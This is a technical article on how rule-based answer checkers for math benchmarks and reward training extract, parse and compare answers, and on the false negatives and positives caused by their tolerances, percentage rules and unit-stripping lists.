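# Limits of symbolic equivalence checking for math answers

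## What an answer checker does

An answer checker is a program that decides whether an answer to a math problem matches the reference answer, the one that the problem set lists as correct. Many papers call the program a verifier and the reference answer the gold answer or ground truth. Today the answers being checked come mostly from language models. Most checkers rely on SymPy, an open-source Python library for computer algebra, which means calculating with symbols as well as digits. For example, SymPy keeps √19 as √19 and computes its square as exactly 19, whereas a pocket calculator would round √19 to 4.3589.

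An answer checker needs to recognize correct answers written in different forms. For example, the reference answer for x² − 2x − 18 = 0 is 1 ± √19, but a correct response might give "1+√19, 1−√19", "{1−√19, 1+√19}", or "(2 ± √76)/2", the unsimplified result of the quadratic formula. If the problem allows decimals, "5.359 and −3.359" is also correct. All four represent the same two numbers, the last after rounding, but none matches the reference answer character for character.

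### Why a program does the grading

The first reason to check answers by program is volume. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) released 12,500 competition problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They wanted to measure each model's accuracy rather than how much its wording overlaps with a reference solution. So they put every final answer inside a `\boxed{}` command, where a program can find it, and wrote the reference answers in fixed forms, with probabilities as simplified fractions and polynomials in decreasing degree. The number of answers to grade has grown since. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts open AI models, re-graded all 3,751 models on its public ranking, each on 1,324 hard MATH problems, for a total of nearly five million answers.

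The second use is training language models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program such as an answer checker computes the rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. The model being trained writes a group of responses to each problem, and the checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The usual training algorithm, GRPO, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

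Suppose a model answers the equation above four times, once in each of the four forms, and the problem allows decimals. A perfect checker gives each answer a reward of 1. Every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from this problem, which is right because it has already solved it. A checker that accepts only the first two forms gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the normalized rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then pushes the model away from two correct answers because of the form they were written in.

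### The two kinds of error

A correct answer that the checker rejects is a false negative. A wrong answer that it accepts is a false positive. Two ratios go with them:

- Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

If a model gives 100 answers and 60 are correct, a checker might accept 54, of which 53 are correct. That is seven false negatives and one false positive. The checker's recall is 53/60, about 88%, and its precision is 53/54, about 98%. The benchmark would report the model's accuracy as 54%, although its true accuracy is 60%.

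False negatives and false positives partly cancel in a benchmark score, as Zhang, Li and Fan (2024) concede about their own comparison of grading scripts in *MARIO Eval*. With seven of each, the checker above would have reported the correct score of 60% while misgrading 14 answers. So a believable score is weak evidence that the checker works. Cancellation helps even less in training, because each response gets its own reward.

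The invented figures are close to real ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based checkers on mathematics, so these programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers. All these figures concern only the final answer. A response that reaches 1 ± √19 through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct, but anyone who wants to reward sound reasoning would have to count it as a false positive too.

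### From the written answer to a verdict

Nearly all checkers extract the final answer from the response, clean its text, parse it, compare it with the reference answer and return yes or no.

**Extraction.** A checker can find an answer easily if the prompt tells the model where to put it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva models, put four worked examples in the prompt, each ending with "Final Answer: The final answer is …", and the checker searched the response for that sentence. A model that doesn't follow the format gets no credit, even if its mathematics is good. Hugging Face's ranking used a version of this rule until 2025, and its old grader found no answer in a response that ended with a boxed 5 followed by the word "cars". After the company changed the grader, the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because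 those models usually box their answers.

The checker in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) follows the now-common rule of taking the last boxed answer in the response or, if there is none, an answer introduced by "the final answer is". It does not fall back on the last number in the text, because a stray digit from the working could happen to equal the reference answer. But if a response boxes 1+√19 and 1−√19 separately, the checker extracts only the second root. The search pattern printed in *Min-$k$ Sampling* (2026) has a bigger flaw. It takes everything from "The final answer is" up to the next full stop or dollar sign, so it returns 5 from "The final answer is 5.359".

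**Cleaning**, which papers usually call normalisation, removes differences in writing that carry no mathematical meaning. The Minerva code deletes words such as "dollars", "mph" and "degrees", takes the comma out of 100,000, and repairs careless LaTeX (the typesetting language in which models write formulas), so that `\frac12` becomes `\frac{1}{2}`. The team compiled its rules by looking through reference answers and model outputs, which would explain why "childrentickets" is on the list of words to delete. Such rules can also destroy information. The same code keeps only what follows the last equals sign. This correctly turns "x = 5" into "5", but also turns "x = 1+√19, x = 1−√19" into "1−√19".

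**Parsing** turns the cleaned text into an expression that a program can calculate with. SymPy stores an expression as a tree. Brown University's *SymPy's Architecture* shows the tree for xy + 3, which has a sum at the top, with the integer 3 and the product of x and y below it. SymPy includes a LaTeX parser, and there are others, such as *latex2sympy2-extended 1.11.0*, which Kydlíček (2026) adapted from an older converter. Text that doesn't fit the parser's grammar produces no tree, so there is nothing to compare. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of harder competition problems, treats every such answer as wrong. An answer with a ± sign, such as 1 ± √19, stands for two numbers, and either the parser or the code around it has to produce both.

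**Comparison.** Two expressions have structural equality if SymPy stores them as the same tree of symbols. They have mathematical equivalence if they denote the same number, function or set, however they look on the page. SymPy's double equals sign tests only the first. SymPy's *Gotchas and Pitfalls* warns newcomers about this with an example that fits in two lines (`**` means "to the power of"):

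```
(x + 1)**2 == x**2 + 2*x + 1               gives False
simplify((x + 1)**2 - (x**2 + 2*x + 1))    gives 0
```

The first line compares a power with a sum of three terms, which have different expression trees. The second subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the difference to 0, so the two are equivalent. A procedure that decides whether an expression equals zero is called a zero test. The checkers in the Minerva paper, *Putnam-AXIOM* and *Entropy Regularization* all test for zero by subtracting and simplifying.

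Because simplifying is slow, a checker usually tries faster comparisons first. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used checker library, starts by comparing the cleaned text and then tests structural equality, which is enough to match a + b with b + a. If these fail for numeric expressions, it also compares values to a set precision and simplifies their difference. It has separate rules for sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities. Some checkers stop much earlier. The one in *Min-$k$ Sampling* compares the cleaned strings and, if they differ, tries to read both as decimal numbers. It cannot match "(2 ± √76)/2" with 1 ± √19 because neither is a decimal number.

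A comparison also depends on what kind of object the answer is. The text "(1, 2)" can mean a point in the plane or all the numbers between 1 and 2. Zhang and colleagues' program therefore determines the type before choosing a comparison. In one of their test problems, which is to find the midpoint of a line segment, the reference answer is (1, 9/2). Two earlier grading scripts, including the one from MATH, rejected the model's answer of (1.0, 4.5). A program that has identified both answers as points can compare them coordinate by coordinate.

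**Verdict.** A checker can fail to reach a verdict. Simplification sometimes runs for a very long time, so the Minerva code stops it after five seconds and counts the answer as wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) argues for recording crashes and timeouts separately, since a checker that crashes on an answer has not judged it. The user may also not know which comparison produced the verdict. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library includes a reward function for MATH problems that compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and as plain text if it isn't, so the same training script can give different rewards on different machines.

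The answers to x² − 2x − 18 = 0 test these steps at different points:

| Correct answer | Step it mainly tests | What the checker has to manage |
|---|---|---|
| 1+√19, 1−√19 | Parsing | Split the ± in the reference answer into two expressions, and read the comma as a separator |
| {1−√19, 1+√19} | Comparison, as sets | Recognise the braces as a set and ignore the order |
| (2 ± √76)/2 | Comparison, as formulas | Find that √76 is 2√19, so that the difference from 1 ± √19 is zero |
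| 5.359 and −3.359 | Comparison, as numbers | Allow for rounding, after cleaning has dealt with the word "and" |

Whether a checker accepts the decimal answer depends on its tolerance, the largest difference at which two numbers still count as equal. The larger root is 5.358899 to six places, so the rounded value, 5.359, is off by about 0.0001. A fixed tolerance of one millionth, the value in *Entropy Regularization*, rejects it. One of the checkers that Xin tested accepts it because it allows a difference of one part in ten thousand, or about 0.0005 here. Whether 5.359 should count depends on what the problem asked for, and most checkers are given only the two answers.

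### Where today's checkers come from

The main checkers build on one another's code and design. The first, from 2021, was the string normaliser that Hendrycks and colleagues released with MATH. It cleaned both answers and then looked for an exact match. In 2022 the Minerva team added the SymPy comparison, which raised measured accuracy on MATH by around one percentage point, such as from 26.5% to 27.6% for the model with 62 billion parameters. OpenAI's grader followed as part of Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues' *PRM800K* (2023), a collection of 800,000 correctness labels for single steps of solutions. It runs the MATH normaliser first and then SymPy. Its developers describe it as conservative, in that it will sometimes reject correct answers, though less often than the MATH code alone. Most of the logic in the grader for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models (2024) is copied from the MATH script,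 with parts taken from PRM800K and others. Math-Verify came out in January 2025 with broader parsing and with comparisons for sets and matrices. In a comparison on MATH that Hugging Face published with it, the measured score was 8.0% with an older evaluation harness, 12.9% with the Qwen grader and 13.3% with Math-Verify. The company presents the highest score as the most accurate, which is plausible given how often older graders reject correct answers, but false positives would also raise a score. PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify* dates the current version, 0.9.0, to 10 January 2026.

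## Reading the written answer into an expression

A checker must parse the model's written answer into an expression before it does any algebra. It compares only that expression, so a parsing error can make it misjudge the answer. LaTeX is awkward to parse because it describes how a formula looks, and formulas that look alike can mean different things. In f(x), for example, f may be a function applied to x or a number multiplied by x.

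### From text to tree

A parser first cuts the string into tokens, the smallest pieces with a meaning of their own. Take `\frac{2+\sqrt{76}}{2}`, the unsimplified form of 1+√19. Its first tokens are `\frac`, `{`, `2`, `+` and `\sqrt`. The parser then fits the tokens to a grammar, which is a list of rules such as "a fraction is `\frac` followed by two groups in braces". Each rule that fits adds a branch to a tree:

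```
fraction
    sum
        2
        square root
            76
    2
```

The last step replaces every node with the matching SymPy object. Programmers rarely write all the parsing code by hand. ANTLR, a tool that generates a parser from a grammar, produced both SymPy's default LaTeX parser and the one by Kydlíček that Math-Verify uses.

The grammar also determines what ambiguous notation means. SymPy's *Parsing* lists the choices of the library's newer LaTeX parser, Lark. Two letters side by side are treated as a product, so a variable called ab becomes a times b. The −1 in `\sin^{-1} x` marks the inverse function, arcsin, while the 4 in `\sin^4 x` is an ordinary power. These are sensible guesses, and they will seldom cause problems if a checker applies them to both answers.

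SymPy's separate reader for plain text, which a checker might use for answers outside LaTeX, needs more care. By default, "2x" is a syntax error because the reader requires a multiplication sign. An option fixes that, but "sin 2x" then comes out as x · sin(2) unless the programmer also turns on a second option and applies the two in the right order. The reader also passes its input to `eval`, the Python function that runs text as code, and the documentation warns against using it on unsanitised input, such as a language model's response.

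### When the text does not fit the grammar

Most checkers count an answer as wrong if the parser can't read it. Lark has no rules for matrices, partial derivatives or a sum over the divisors of a number, so a correct answer in any of these forms fails. An unreadable reference answer is worse. Unless the checker also compares the raw text, every response to that problem is marked wrong, so a model learns nothing from it in training.

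A partial parse is harder to notice than an error. SymPy's default parser reads the unfinished expression `x -` as x, without a warning, because it tries to recover from common mistakes unless the programmer sets `strict=True`. SymPy's developers expect the list of tolerated mistakes to change between releases. Lark raises an error on the same input. The error is better for a checker because it shows up in a log, whereas x looks like any other answer.

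Hugging Face found a more damaging case in the old grader for its model ranking, which read the plane equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. The parser's grammar was probably not at fault, although the company lists this as a partial parse. The grader followed the Minerva procedure, whose cleaning step keeps only what comes after the last equals sign, so the parser would have received only the 0. The procedure cleans the reference answer the same way, so any plane equation with 0 on the right passes, including wrong ones such as x + y + z = 0. A model that writes the correct plane as 2x + 4y + z = 19 fails.

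The Minerva cleaning rules can also corrupt an expression by deleting "ft", the abbreviation for feet. Those letters also occur in `\left`, the LaTeX command for an opening bracket that grows with its contents, so `\left(` becomes `\le(`, and `\le` is the command for ≤. Code descended from these rules is still in use. *MATH*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's collection of benchmarks, lists the Minerva comparison as one of three ways to score the dataset, and its changelog records a May 2026 fix to the handling of single dollar signs.

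### The re-grading of 3,751 models

Hugging Face's re-grading in February 2025 gives an idea of how much such failures cost. Like the Minerva checker, the old grader accepted an answer only in a fixed closing sentence, which five worked examples in the prompt showed to the model. It lost correct answers at extraction, parsing and comparison:

| Step | Input | Old grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
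| Extraction | A response that ends by giving a perimeter as "14 + 7√2 inches" | Found no answer | 14 + 7√2 |
| Parsing | A 2 × 2 matrix of fractions | Returned nothing | The matrix |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | Different | Equal |

Replacing the old grader with Math-Verify raised the average score by 4.66 percentage points, or about 61 of the 1,324 problems, but the gains varied widely between models. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the math ranking, and some models climbed 200 places or more in the overall ranking, where math was only one of several tests. The old rankings had therefore depended partly on how each model worded its last sentence.

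Hugging Face did not publish how much of the gain came from extracting answers and how much from comparing them better, but some of this can be inferred. Extraction accounts for the DeepSeek gains. It must also explain most of the extreme cases, in which models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems, because trouble with matrices and rounding would not make a grader wrongly reject nine out of ten answers it had found.

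The cause of the average gains in algebra is less clear. These gains were the largest of any subject, at 8.27 points for Algebra and 6.93 for Prealgebra. Hugging Face believes this is because these problems often have sets or matrices as answers, which Math-Verify handles better, so the gains would come from parsing and comparison. But they could also come from extraction. A grader marks an answer it can't find as wrong, which lowers the score only if the answer was correct. Fixing extraction therefore raises scores most in subjects where models are most often right, and algebra is usually among those. Running the new extraction with the old comparison would separate the two effects.

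Other evidence also suggests that extraction affects scores more than the method of comparing answers does. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method alone can change a MATH score by up to 10 points, whereas adding SymPy's comparison to string matching changed the Minerva scores by about one point. These figures come from different models and graders, so the comparison is rough.

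The old rule was deliberate. In September 2024, forum user SandInTheDunes asked the leaderboard team why a strong model had such a low math score, in a thread titled *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. The team replied that the model gave good answers in the wrong format, and that it penalised this intentionally because users need models that can follow the format of their examples. That is fair to test, but including it in a math score makes the score ambiguous, since a low score may mean poor algebra or an unexpected closing sentence. Five months later, the company called this scoring behaviour an issue and fixed it.

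### How one team chose a checker

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe choosing a checker to provide rewards for training. They considered five: the MATH script as adapted in the training library verl, the checkers from the PRIME, Qwen2.5 and DeepScaleR projects, and Math-Verify.

They first checked by hand how each of the five parsers read the answers to a small set of problems, and ruled out two. The Qwen2.5 checker dropped the exponent from a boxed a², so it couldn't tell a² from a, and the PRIME checker sometimes stalled. The team then ran the remaining three on solutions that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written for problems from NuminaMath-1.5, a large public collection. For each problem, they counted how many solutions each checker accepted and compared the results with human judgments. The MATH script and DeepScaleR's checker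 both accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than Math-Verify did.

The team chose Math-Verify but reported no error rates, so their results support little more than a ranking of these checkers as they stood in early 2025. They also noted that Math-Verify still made mistakes on unusual formatting and on expressions it didn't support, such as those in problems with several answers.

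The finished reward function takes the answer that follows the model's reasoning, parses it with Math-Verify and converts the result back into text. If that text equals the reference answer, the function marks the response correct. Otherwise, it puts the reference answer inside `\boxed{}`, parses it too, and compares the two expressions with Math-Verify. He et al. call the box crucial because parsing the reference answer without it can change the expression.

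They don't explain why, but the reason may be how Math-Verify extracts answers. Its `parse` function is designed to find an answer in a long response. According to Hugging Face's description, it tries a series of search patterns from most specific to most general, gives priority to the last match in the text, and returns the first candidate that converts to a SymPy expression. The LaTeX patterns can't match a reference answer such as `3\sqrt{2}` if it has no box or dollar signs around it. A looser pattern for plain numbers may then pick out the 3 or the 2. The library has separate settings for bare reference answers, but users have to know about them.

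The same search order can make a parsing failure in a response look like a wrong answer. If a boxed answer uses notation outside the grammar, the function can't convert it and may go on to a weaker candidate, such as a number from the working.

### Testing the parser before using it

Most of these failures are cheap to find, and none of the tests for them needs a language model or a human grader.

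The response and the reference answer should be parsed the same way. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* has a simple option for this, which wraps both in LaTeX with the same function before parsing them. Skipping this step can have a large effect. When Xin compared reference answers with boxed copies of themselves, Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of the copies with its default LaTeX settings and 8.0% with the settings for plain expressions. Xin considers these undocumented design choices rather than defects, which is reasonable, but they would still harm a training run.

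Next, the checker should log what it parsed as well as its verdict. The evaluation toolkit OpenCompass includes an evaluator, built on Math-Verify, that returns the parsed form of both answers along with the score. A reader who sees "2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0" next to "0" in such a log can tell what went wrong. The log should also name the checker, its version, its extraction settings and the ANTLR version, since Xin notes that the parser's behavior varies between ANTLR versions. The settings matter at least as much as the choice of library. In Xin's audit, the two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs.

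Then comes the self-match test, in which the checker grades every reference answer against itself. Every verdict should be "correct". Xin cites a Hugging Face guidebook for an evaluation harness that accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, which would cost even a perfect model about six points. With Math-Verify the test takes a few lines:

```
from math_verify import parse, verify

for answer in reference_answers:
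    read = parse("\\boxed{" + answer + "}")
    print(answer, "->", read, verify(read, read))
```

The printed expressions matter as much as the verdicts because Math-Verify compares the text first, so two identical strings can match even if the parser handled neither correctly. Changing one copy slightly makes the test harder to pass by luck. Xin found that both Math-Verify configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when followed by a full stop or a line break, and that spaces and punctuation accounted for most of the rejections in both. It is therefore worth repeating the test with a full stop, with a line break, and with `\dfrac` (the same fraction, printed larger) in place of `\frac`.

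He et al. used a related test to clean their training data. They had Math-Verify extract the final answer from each problem's written solution, and kept only the problems whose extracted answer matched the stored one. This removes problems with wrong reference answers and problems whose answers the checker can't read. It also biases the training set towards answers that are easy to parse. Inspecting the discarded problems can help in deciding whether to repair the parser instead.

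The self-match test can't detect a partial parse that damages both copies in the same way. The old leaderboard grader would have passed the test on the plane equation, because it would have read both copies as 0. One can catch such cases by comparing the reference answers of different problems and inspecting every match between answers written differently. Some of these matches will be harmless, such as 1/2 and 0.5, but a match between two different planes is an error.

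## Comparing numbers, percentages and units

When both answers are numbers, a checker that requires them to be exactly equal would reject many correct answers. Computers store most decimals as binary fractions that are slightly off, so in Python 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004 rather than 0.3. People and language models also round their answers, for example by giving 600/7 as 85.71.

Storage errors are around one part in 10¹⁶, while rounding errors are often one part in a thousand or ten thousand. Checkers usually use a single tolerance for both. The default tolerances of popular checkers differ by a factor of 100,000, apparently because some developers were considering only storage errors and others also wanted to accept rounded answers.

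### How close counts as equal

Let a be the model's answer and r the reference answer. Checkers mostly use one of these tests:

- Absolute tolerance: |a − r| ≤ ε, where ε is a fixed number such as 0.01.
- Relative tolerance: |a − r| ≤ ρ × |r|, so the allowed difference grows with the reference answer.
- Rounding: round a and r to n decimal places and require the results to be identical.

The Qwen2.5-Math grader, which inclusionAI (2025) copied into its training system AReaL, uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. It calls Python's `isclose` function, which multiplies ρ by the larger of the two numbers instead of by r, but this rarely changes the result. DART-Math, the evaluation tool described in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, allows a relative difference of 10⁻⁹ or an absolute difference of 10⁻⁸. Math-Verify rounds to six decimal places by default, and CAMEL-AI's wrapper sets the same value.

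The three settings give different verdicts on ordinary answers:

| Answer | Reference | Relative 10⁻⁴ | Relative 10⁻⁹ or absolute 10⁻⁸ | Six decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.71 | 600/7 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.3333 | 1/3 | Passes, barely | Fails | Fails |
| 0.333333 | 1/3 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 33.3 | 100/3 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 10,001 | 10,000 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

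In the first row, 600/7 is 85.714286, so 85.71 is off by about 0.0043. Dividing by 600/7 gives a relative difference of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half of what the Qwen grader allows. A checker that rounds to six places compares 85.710000 with 85.714286 and rejects the answer.

The answer in the second row passes by coincidence. The difference between 0.3333 and 1/3 is exactly 1/30,000, which is also 10⁻⁴ times 1/3. The result therefore depends on tiny errors in how Python stores the two numbers, which in this case cause the check to accept the answer.

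At a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, an answer correctly rounded to five significant figures always passes, one rounded to four may fail, and one rounded to three rarely passes. Rounding to four figures changes a number by at most half a unit in the fourth figure. If those four figures, read as a whole number, are 5,000 or more, the relative error is at most 0.5/5,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the answer always passes. Below 5,000 it may fail. For example, 6.667 passes for 20/3 but 2.667 fails for 8/3, though both are correctly rounded. If the problem in the first section asked for its larger root, 1+√19, to two decimal places, the right answer would be 5.36, but a checker with the exact root as its reference answer would reject it because the relative difference is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

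Each test can also give wrong results for small numbers. To six decimal places, 3.54 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ are both 0.000000, so a wrong answer can pass. A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ allows no error when the reference answer is 0, because 10⁻⁴ times 0 is 0. The test therefore rejects a model's formula that evaluates to 10⁻¹⁶ through storage errors. DART-Math's extra absolute tolerance prevents this, but it also treats any two numbers within 10⁻⁸ of each other as equal.

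### When the reference answer is the rounded one

Suppose the two answers in the fourth row of the table are swapped, so that the problem set lists 33.3 and the model answers 100/3. All three settings still reject the model's answer, even though it is more exact than the reference.

In January 2025 a user ran test cases from the Qwen grader through Math-Verify and reported that it rejected this pair, as well as a pair of intervals, one ending in 2.6667 and the other in 8/3. (In the same run, Math-Verify wrongly accepted 1 for 2½, presumably because it read the mixed number as 2 times ½.) In *Allow precission inference from gold*, the maintainer hynky1999 (2025) first proposed counting the digits of the decimal and rounding the fraction to match. He then decided against it because he expected many false positives, and suggested that users fix their reference answers or tell the model how many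 decimals to give.

His worry is reasonable, because a reference answer of 0.3 may be a rounded 1/3 or exactly three tenths, and the text is the same in both cases. In the second case, the proposed rule would wrongly accept 1/3. But his solution assumes that someone will go through the problem set. Hugging Face advises Math-Verify users whose reference answers contain decimals to set the precision themselves. A single precision won't work for a set that contains both 33.3 and 2.6667, because comparing to one decimal place is right for the first but would accept 2.74 for the second.

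The Qwen grader's code contains a similar rule, but a developer has commented it out. The rule rounds the model's answer to as many decimal places as the reference answer has, so 100/3 matches 33.3. If the reference answer is a whole number, the rule rounds to the nearest integer, so it would accept (1+√5)/2, about 1.618, for 2 and (34+√1358)/16, about 4.43, for 4. Both pairs are among the test cases in inclusionAI's copy of the file, so they may be why the developers dropped the rule. The active code still treats matrices more leniently than single numbers. If a matrix fails the usual entry-by-entry comparison, the grader rounds the entries to three decimal places and tries again.

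Storing a tolerance with each problem avoids having to guess one. OlympiadBench, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, gives an error range with its numerical questions, and DART-Math uses that range by default. Software for human students often works this way. In Wolfram's *"Number" (Comparison Method)*, the default tolerance is 0, apart from storage errors, and whoever sets the question can enter a larger absolute tolerance. Few of the large problem sets used for training have a tolerance field.

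A rounded constant causes the same problem as a rounded answer. A student who takes π as 3.14 gets 78.5 for 25π, while the value to four places is 78.5398. The relative difference is 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the usual limit. NVIDIA's *VLMEvalKit / math_utils /grader.py* (2024) lets the user choose the value of π, apparently for this reason, since its test cases include 78.5 for 25π and 36.571428… for 24 + 4π, which comes from taking π as 22/7. The user still has to choose one value per comparison. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻³ would accept both answers without special treatment of π, but it would also accept more wrong answers to problems with large results.

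### Off-by-one answers to problems with large results

Under a relative tolerance ρ, an answer that is off by d passes once the reference answer reaches about d/ρ. With ρ = 10⁻⁴, an error of 1 passes when the reference answer is about 10,000 or more, and an error of 10 passes from about 100,000. If the reference answer is 1,000,000, the checker accepts every integer from 999,900 to 1,000,100, and 200 of those 201 integers are wrong. With ρ = 10⁻³, an error of 1 passes from about 1,000.

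This matters because off-by-one errors are common. Someone who counts fence posts instead of the gaps between them, or includes an endpoint that doesn't belong, gets an answer exactly 1 too high. Counting problems also tend to have large answers.

Xin measured the effect in September 2026 by testing four checkers on wrong answers that differed from the reference answer by one. Two configurations of Math-Verify and a text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project rejected every wrong answer. The fourth checker, a cascade that Xin built for comparison, compares text, then numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then formulas. It rejected all 1,081 wrong answers where the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more.

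The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% mainly reflects the test data. It equals the share of reference answers in the sample that were 10,000 or more (206 of 1,287). On problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, the same checker would accept no off-by-one answers, so a team that tested it only on AIME problems would miss the fault. On counting problems with six-digit answers, the rate would be 100%.

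Xin did not test the Qwen grader, but it should behave like the cascade because its code has the same tolerance and no separate rule for integers. According to a comment in that code, the relative tolerance has a "significant impact" on results for GSM-Hard, a version of a grade-school problem set with much larger numbers.

Lowering ρ raises the threshold above which off-by-one answers pass, but doesn't remove it. At DART-Math's ρ of 10⁻⁹, the threshold is about a billion, which is high enough for most problem sets, but the rounded answer 85.71 no longer passes for 600/7.

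### Exact tests for integers

One remedy is to compare integers exactly, as cobi-inc's *Math Grader* does, following the logic of OpenAI's PRM800K grader. If only one answer is written as an integer, it rejects the pair without calculating anything. If both are integers, it subtracts them and requires exactly 0. So 10,001 fails when the reference answer is 10,000, and an integer that is off by one fails however large the reference answer is.

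The strict rule can reject good answers when the reference is a whole number only because someone rounded it. Suppose a problem asks how much $10,000 grows to in ten years at 5% interest. The answer is $16,288.95, but the problem set may list 16,289. The rule then rejects 16,288.95, although it is more exact than the reference. It also rejects 10/2 for 5. The grader has no tolerance for other numbers either, so it rejects 0.333333 for 1/3.

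With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the checker accepts 16,288.95 as it should, but also 16,288 and 16,290. A compromise is to compare exactly only if both values are whole numbers, and to use the tolerance otherwise:

```
from fractions import Fraction

def same_number(given, reference):
    a, r = Fraction(given), Fraction(reference)
    if a.denominator == 1 and r.denominator == 1:
        return a == r
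    return abs(a - r) <= Fraction(1, 10000) * abs(r)
```

This function accepts 85.71 for 600/7 and 16288.95 for 16289, and rejects 10001 for 10000. Python's `Fraction` type calculates exactly, so 0.3333 passes for 1/3 because the difference equals the limit, and rounding error can't change the result. `Fraction` also distinguishes very long integers, whereas floating-point numbers can store neighboring integers as the same number above about 9 × 10¹⁵.

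Two gaps remain. The function still accepts 10,000.5 for 10,000, though few models are likely to write that by mistake. It also rejects 16,288 for 16,289, even if the model only rounded down at the end.

### Percentages

A model can write ten percent as 10%, 0.1 or, if the question was "What percent…?", 10. Reference answers in problem sets are just as inconsistent. Hugging Face lists converting 10% to 0.1 among Math-Verify's features. The conversion is mathematically correct, but a checker that did only this would reject "10%" when the reference answer is 10.

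The Qwen grader has a cruder solution. Its cleaning step deletes the percent sign from both answers. When it then compares two numbers, it accepts the model's answer if it is within the tolerance of r, r/100 or 100r, where r is the reference answer. For example, a model's answer of "10%" becomes 10 and matches a reference answer of 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 = 10.

The percent sign is gone by then, so the rule applies to every pair of numbers, even when the problem doesn't involve percentages. If the reference answer is 5, the grader accepts 0.05 and 500. It therefore accepts some real mistakes. For example, a model that forgets to divide by 100 when calculating 5% of 300 answers 1,500, and the grader accepts this even though the correct answer is 15. The grader also applies the rule to each coordinate of a point separately, so it accepts (1, 450) when the reference answer is (1, 4.5).

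The rule also misses cases it seems meant to cover. It runs only if both answers are plain numbers, which excludes LaTeX fractions. If the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}` and the model writes "50%", the grader's later symbolic step compares 50 with 0.5 without trying the factor of 100, and rejects the answer. This affects probabilities in particular, because the MATH data set stores them as fractions.

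The code contains a function that reads "10%" as 0.1, but in normal use the grader deletes the percent sign before this function runs. A developer who reads only the comparison code could easily conclude that the grader handles percentages properly.

Other projects have adopted the rule. The NVIDIA grader deletes the percent sign and tries the same three values. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified version of the Qwen code, does the same but describes the comparison as strict. DART-Math is more careful, with tests that require 3.04 to match 0.0304 but 1 not to match 100, whereas the Qwen grader accepts both pairs. DART-Math also uses a looser relative tolerance of 10⁻³ for percentages, so 66.7% matches 2/3.

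A safer rule would keep the percent sign until the comparison. An answer with the sign could then be read two ways, so "10%" could match 10 or 0.1, while an answer without it could be read only one way. This rule accepts "50%" for 1/2 and rejects 1,500 for 15. It also rejects a bare 0.1 when the reference answer is a bare 10, which is fair if the question asked for a percentage. If a checker uses the broad rule, users can usually turn that rule off instead. The `include_percentage` option controls it in the Qwen, NVIDIA and DART-Math code, and is on by default in all three.

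### Removing units

Most checkers discard units. Math-Verify turns "10 cm" into 10, and Hugging Face recommends keeping this setting on even for training, where it otherwise advises stricter settings. Removing the unit is harmless if the question already specifies it, as in "How many centimetres…?"

A checker has to recognize a unit before it can remove it. The Qwen code uses a list of about 130 words. A comment says they come mainly from MathQA, a collection of multiple-choice word problems. The list includes real units such as "kg", "acre" and "ohm", but also "monkey", "soldier", "toy" and "apple", since a problem may ask how many monkeys there are. It also includes the misspelling "m sqaure". The developers seem to have added whatever they found after a number.

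Some entries are not units at all, and deleting them changes the answer:

| Reference answer | Wrong answer that passes | What both become |
|---|---|---|
| 5 am | 5 pm | 5 |
| 3 miles east | 3 miles west | 3 |
| 10% increase | 10% decrease | 10 |
| 3 hours | 3 minutes | 3 |

The single letters on the list, which are a, c, d, g, h, l, m, o, s and t, do more damage. Some are abbreviations for units, and the code deletes them wherever they stand between two characters that aren't letters, digits or underscores. This turns (a+5)(b+2) into (+5)(b+2). That pair is among the test cases in inclusionAI's copy of the grader, so someone has probably run into the problem. If the cleaning damages the model's answer and the reference answer in the same way, a correct answer still passes, but so does the wrong answer (c+5)(b+2). A model that answers a+5 also gets credit when the reference answer is 5,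 because "+5" is another way to write 5.

The list also contains "a .", "b ." and so on up to "h .", probably to remove the labels of multiple-choice options. The code treats these entries as regular expressions, in which a full stop matches any character, so "b ." also matches the start of "b + 2" and the grader reads that answer as 2. "b+2" without spaces is unaffected, so if that is the reference answer, a model that writes "b + 2" is marked wrong. The fault may have survived because most algebra problems use x, y and z, which are not on the list.

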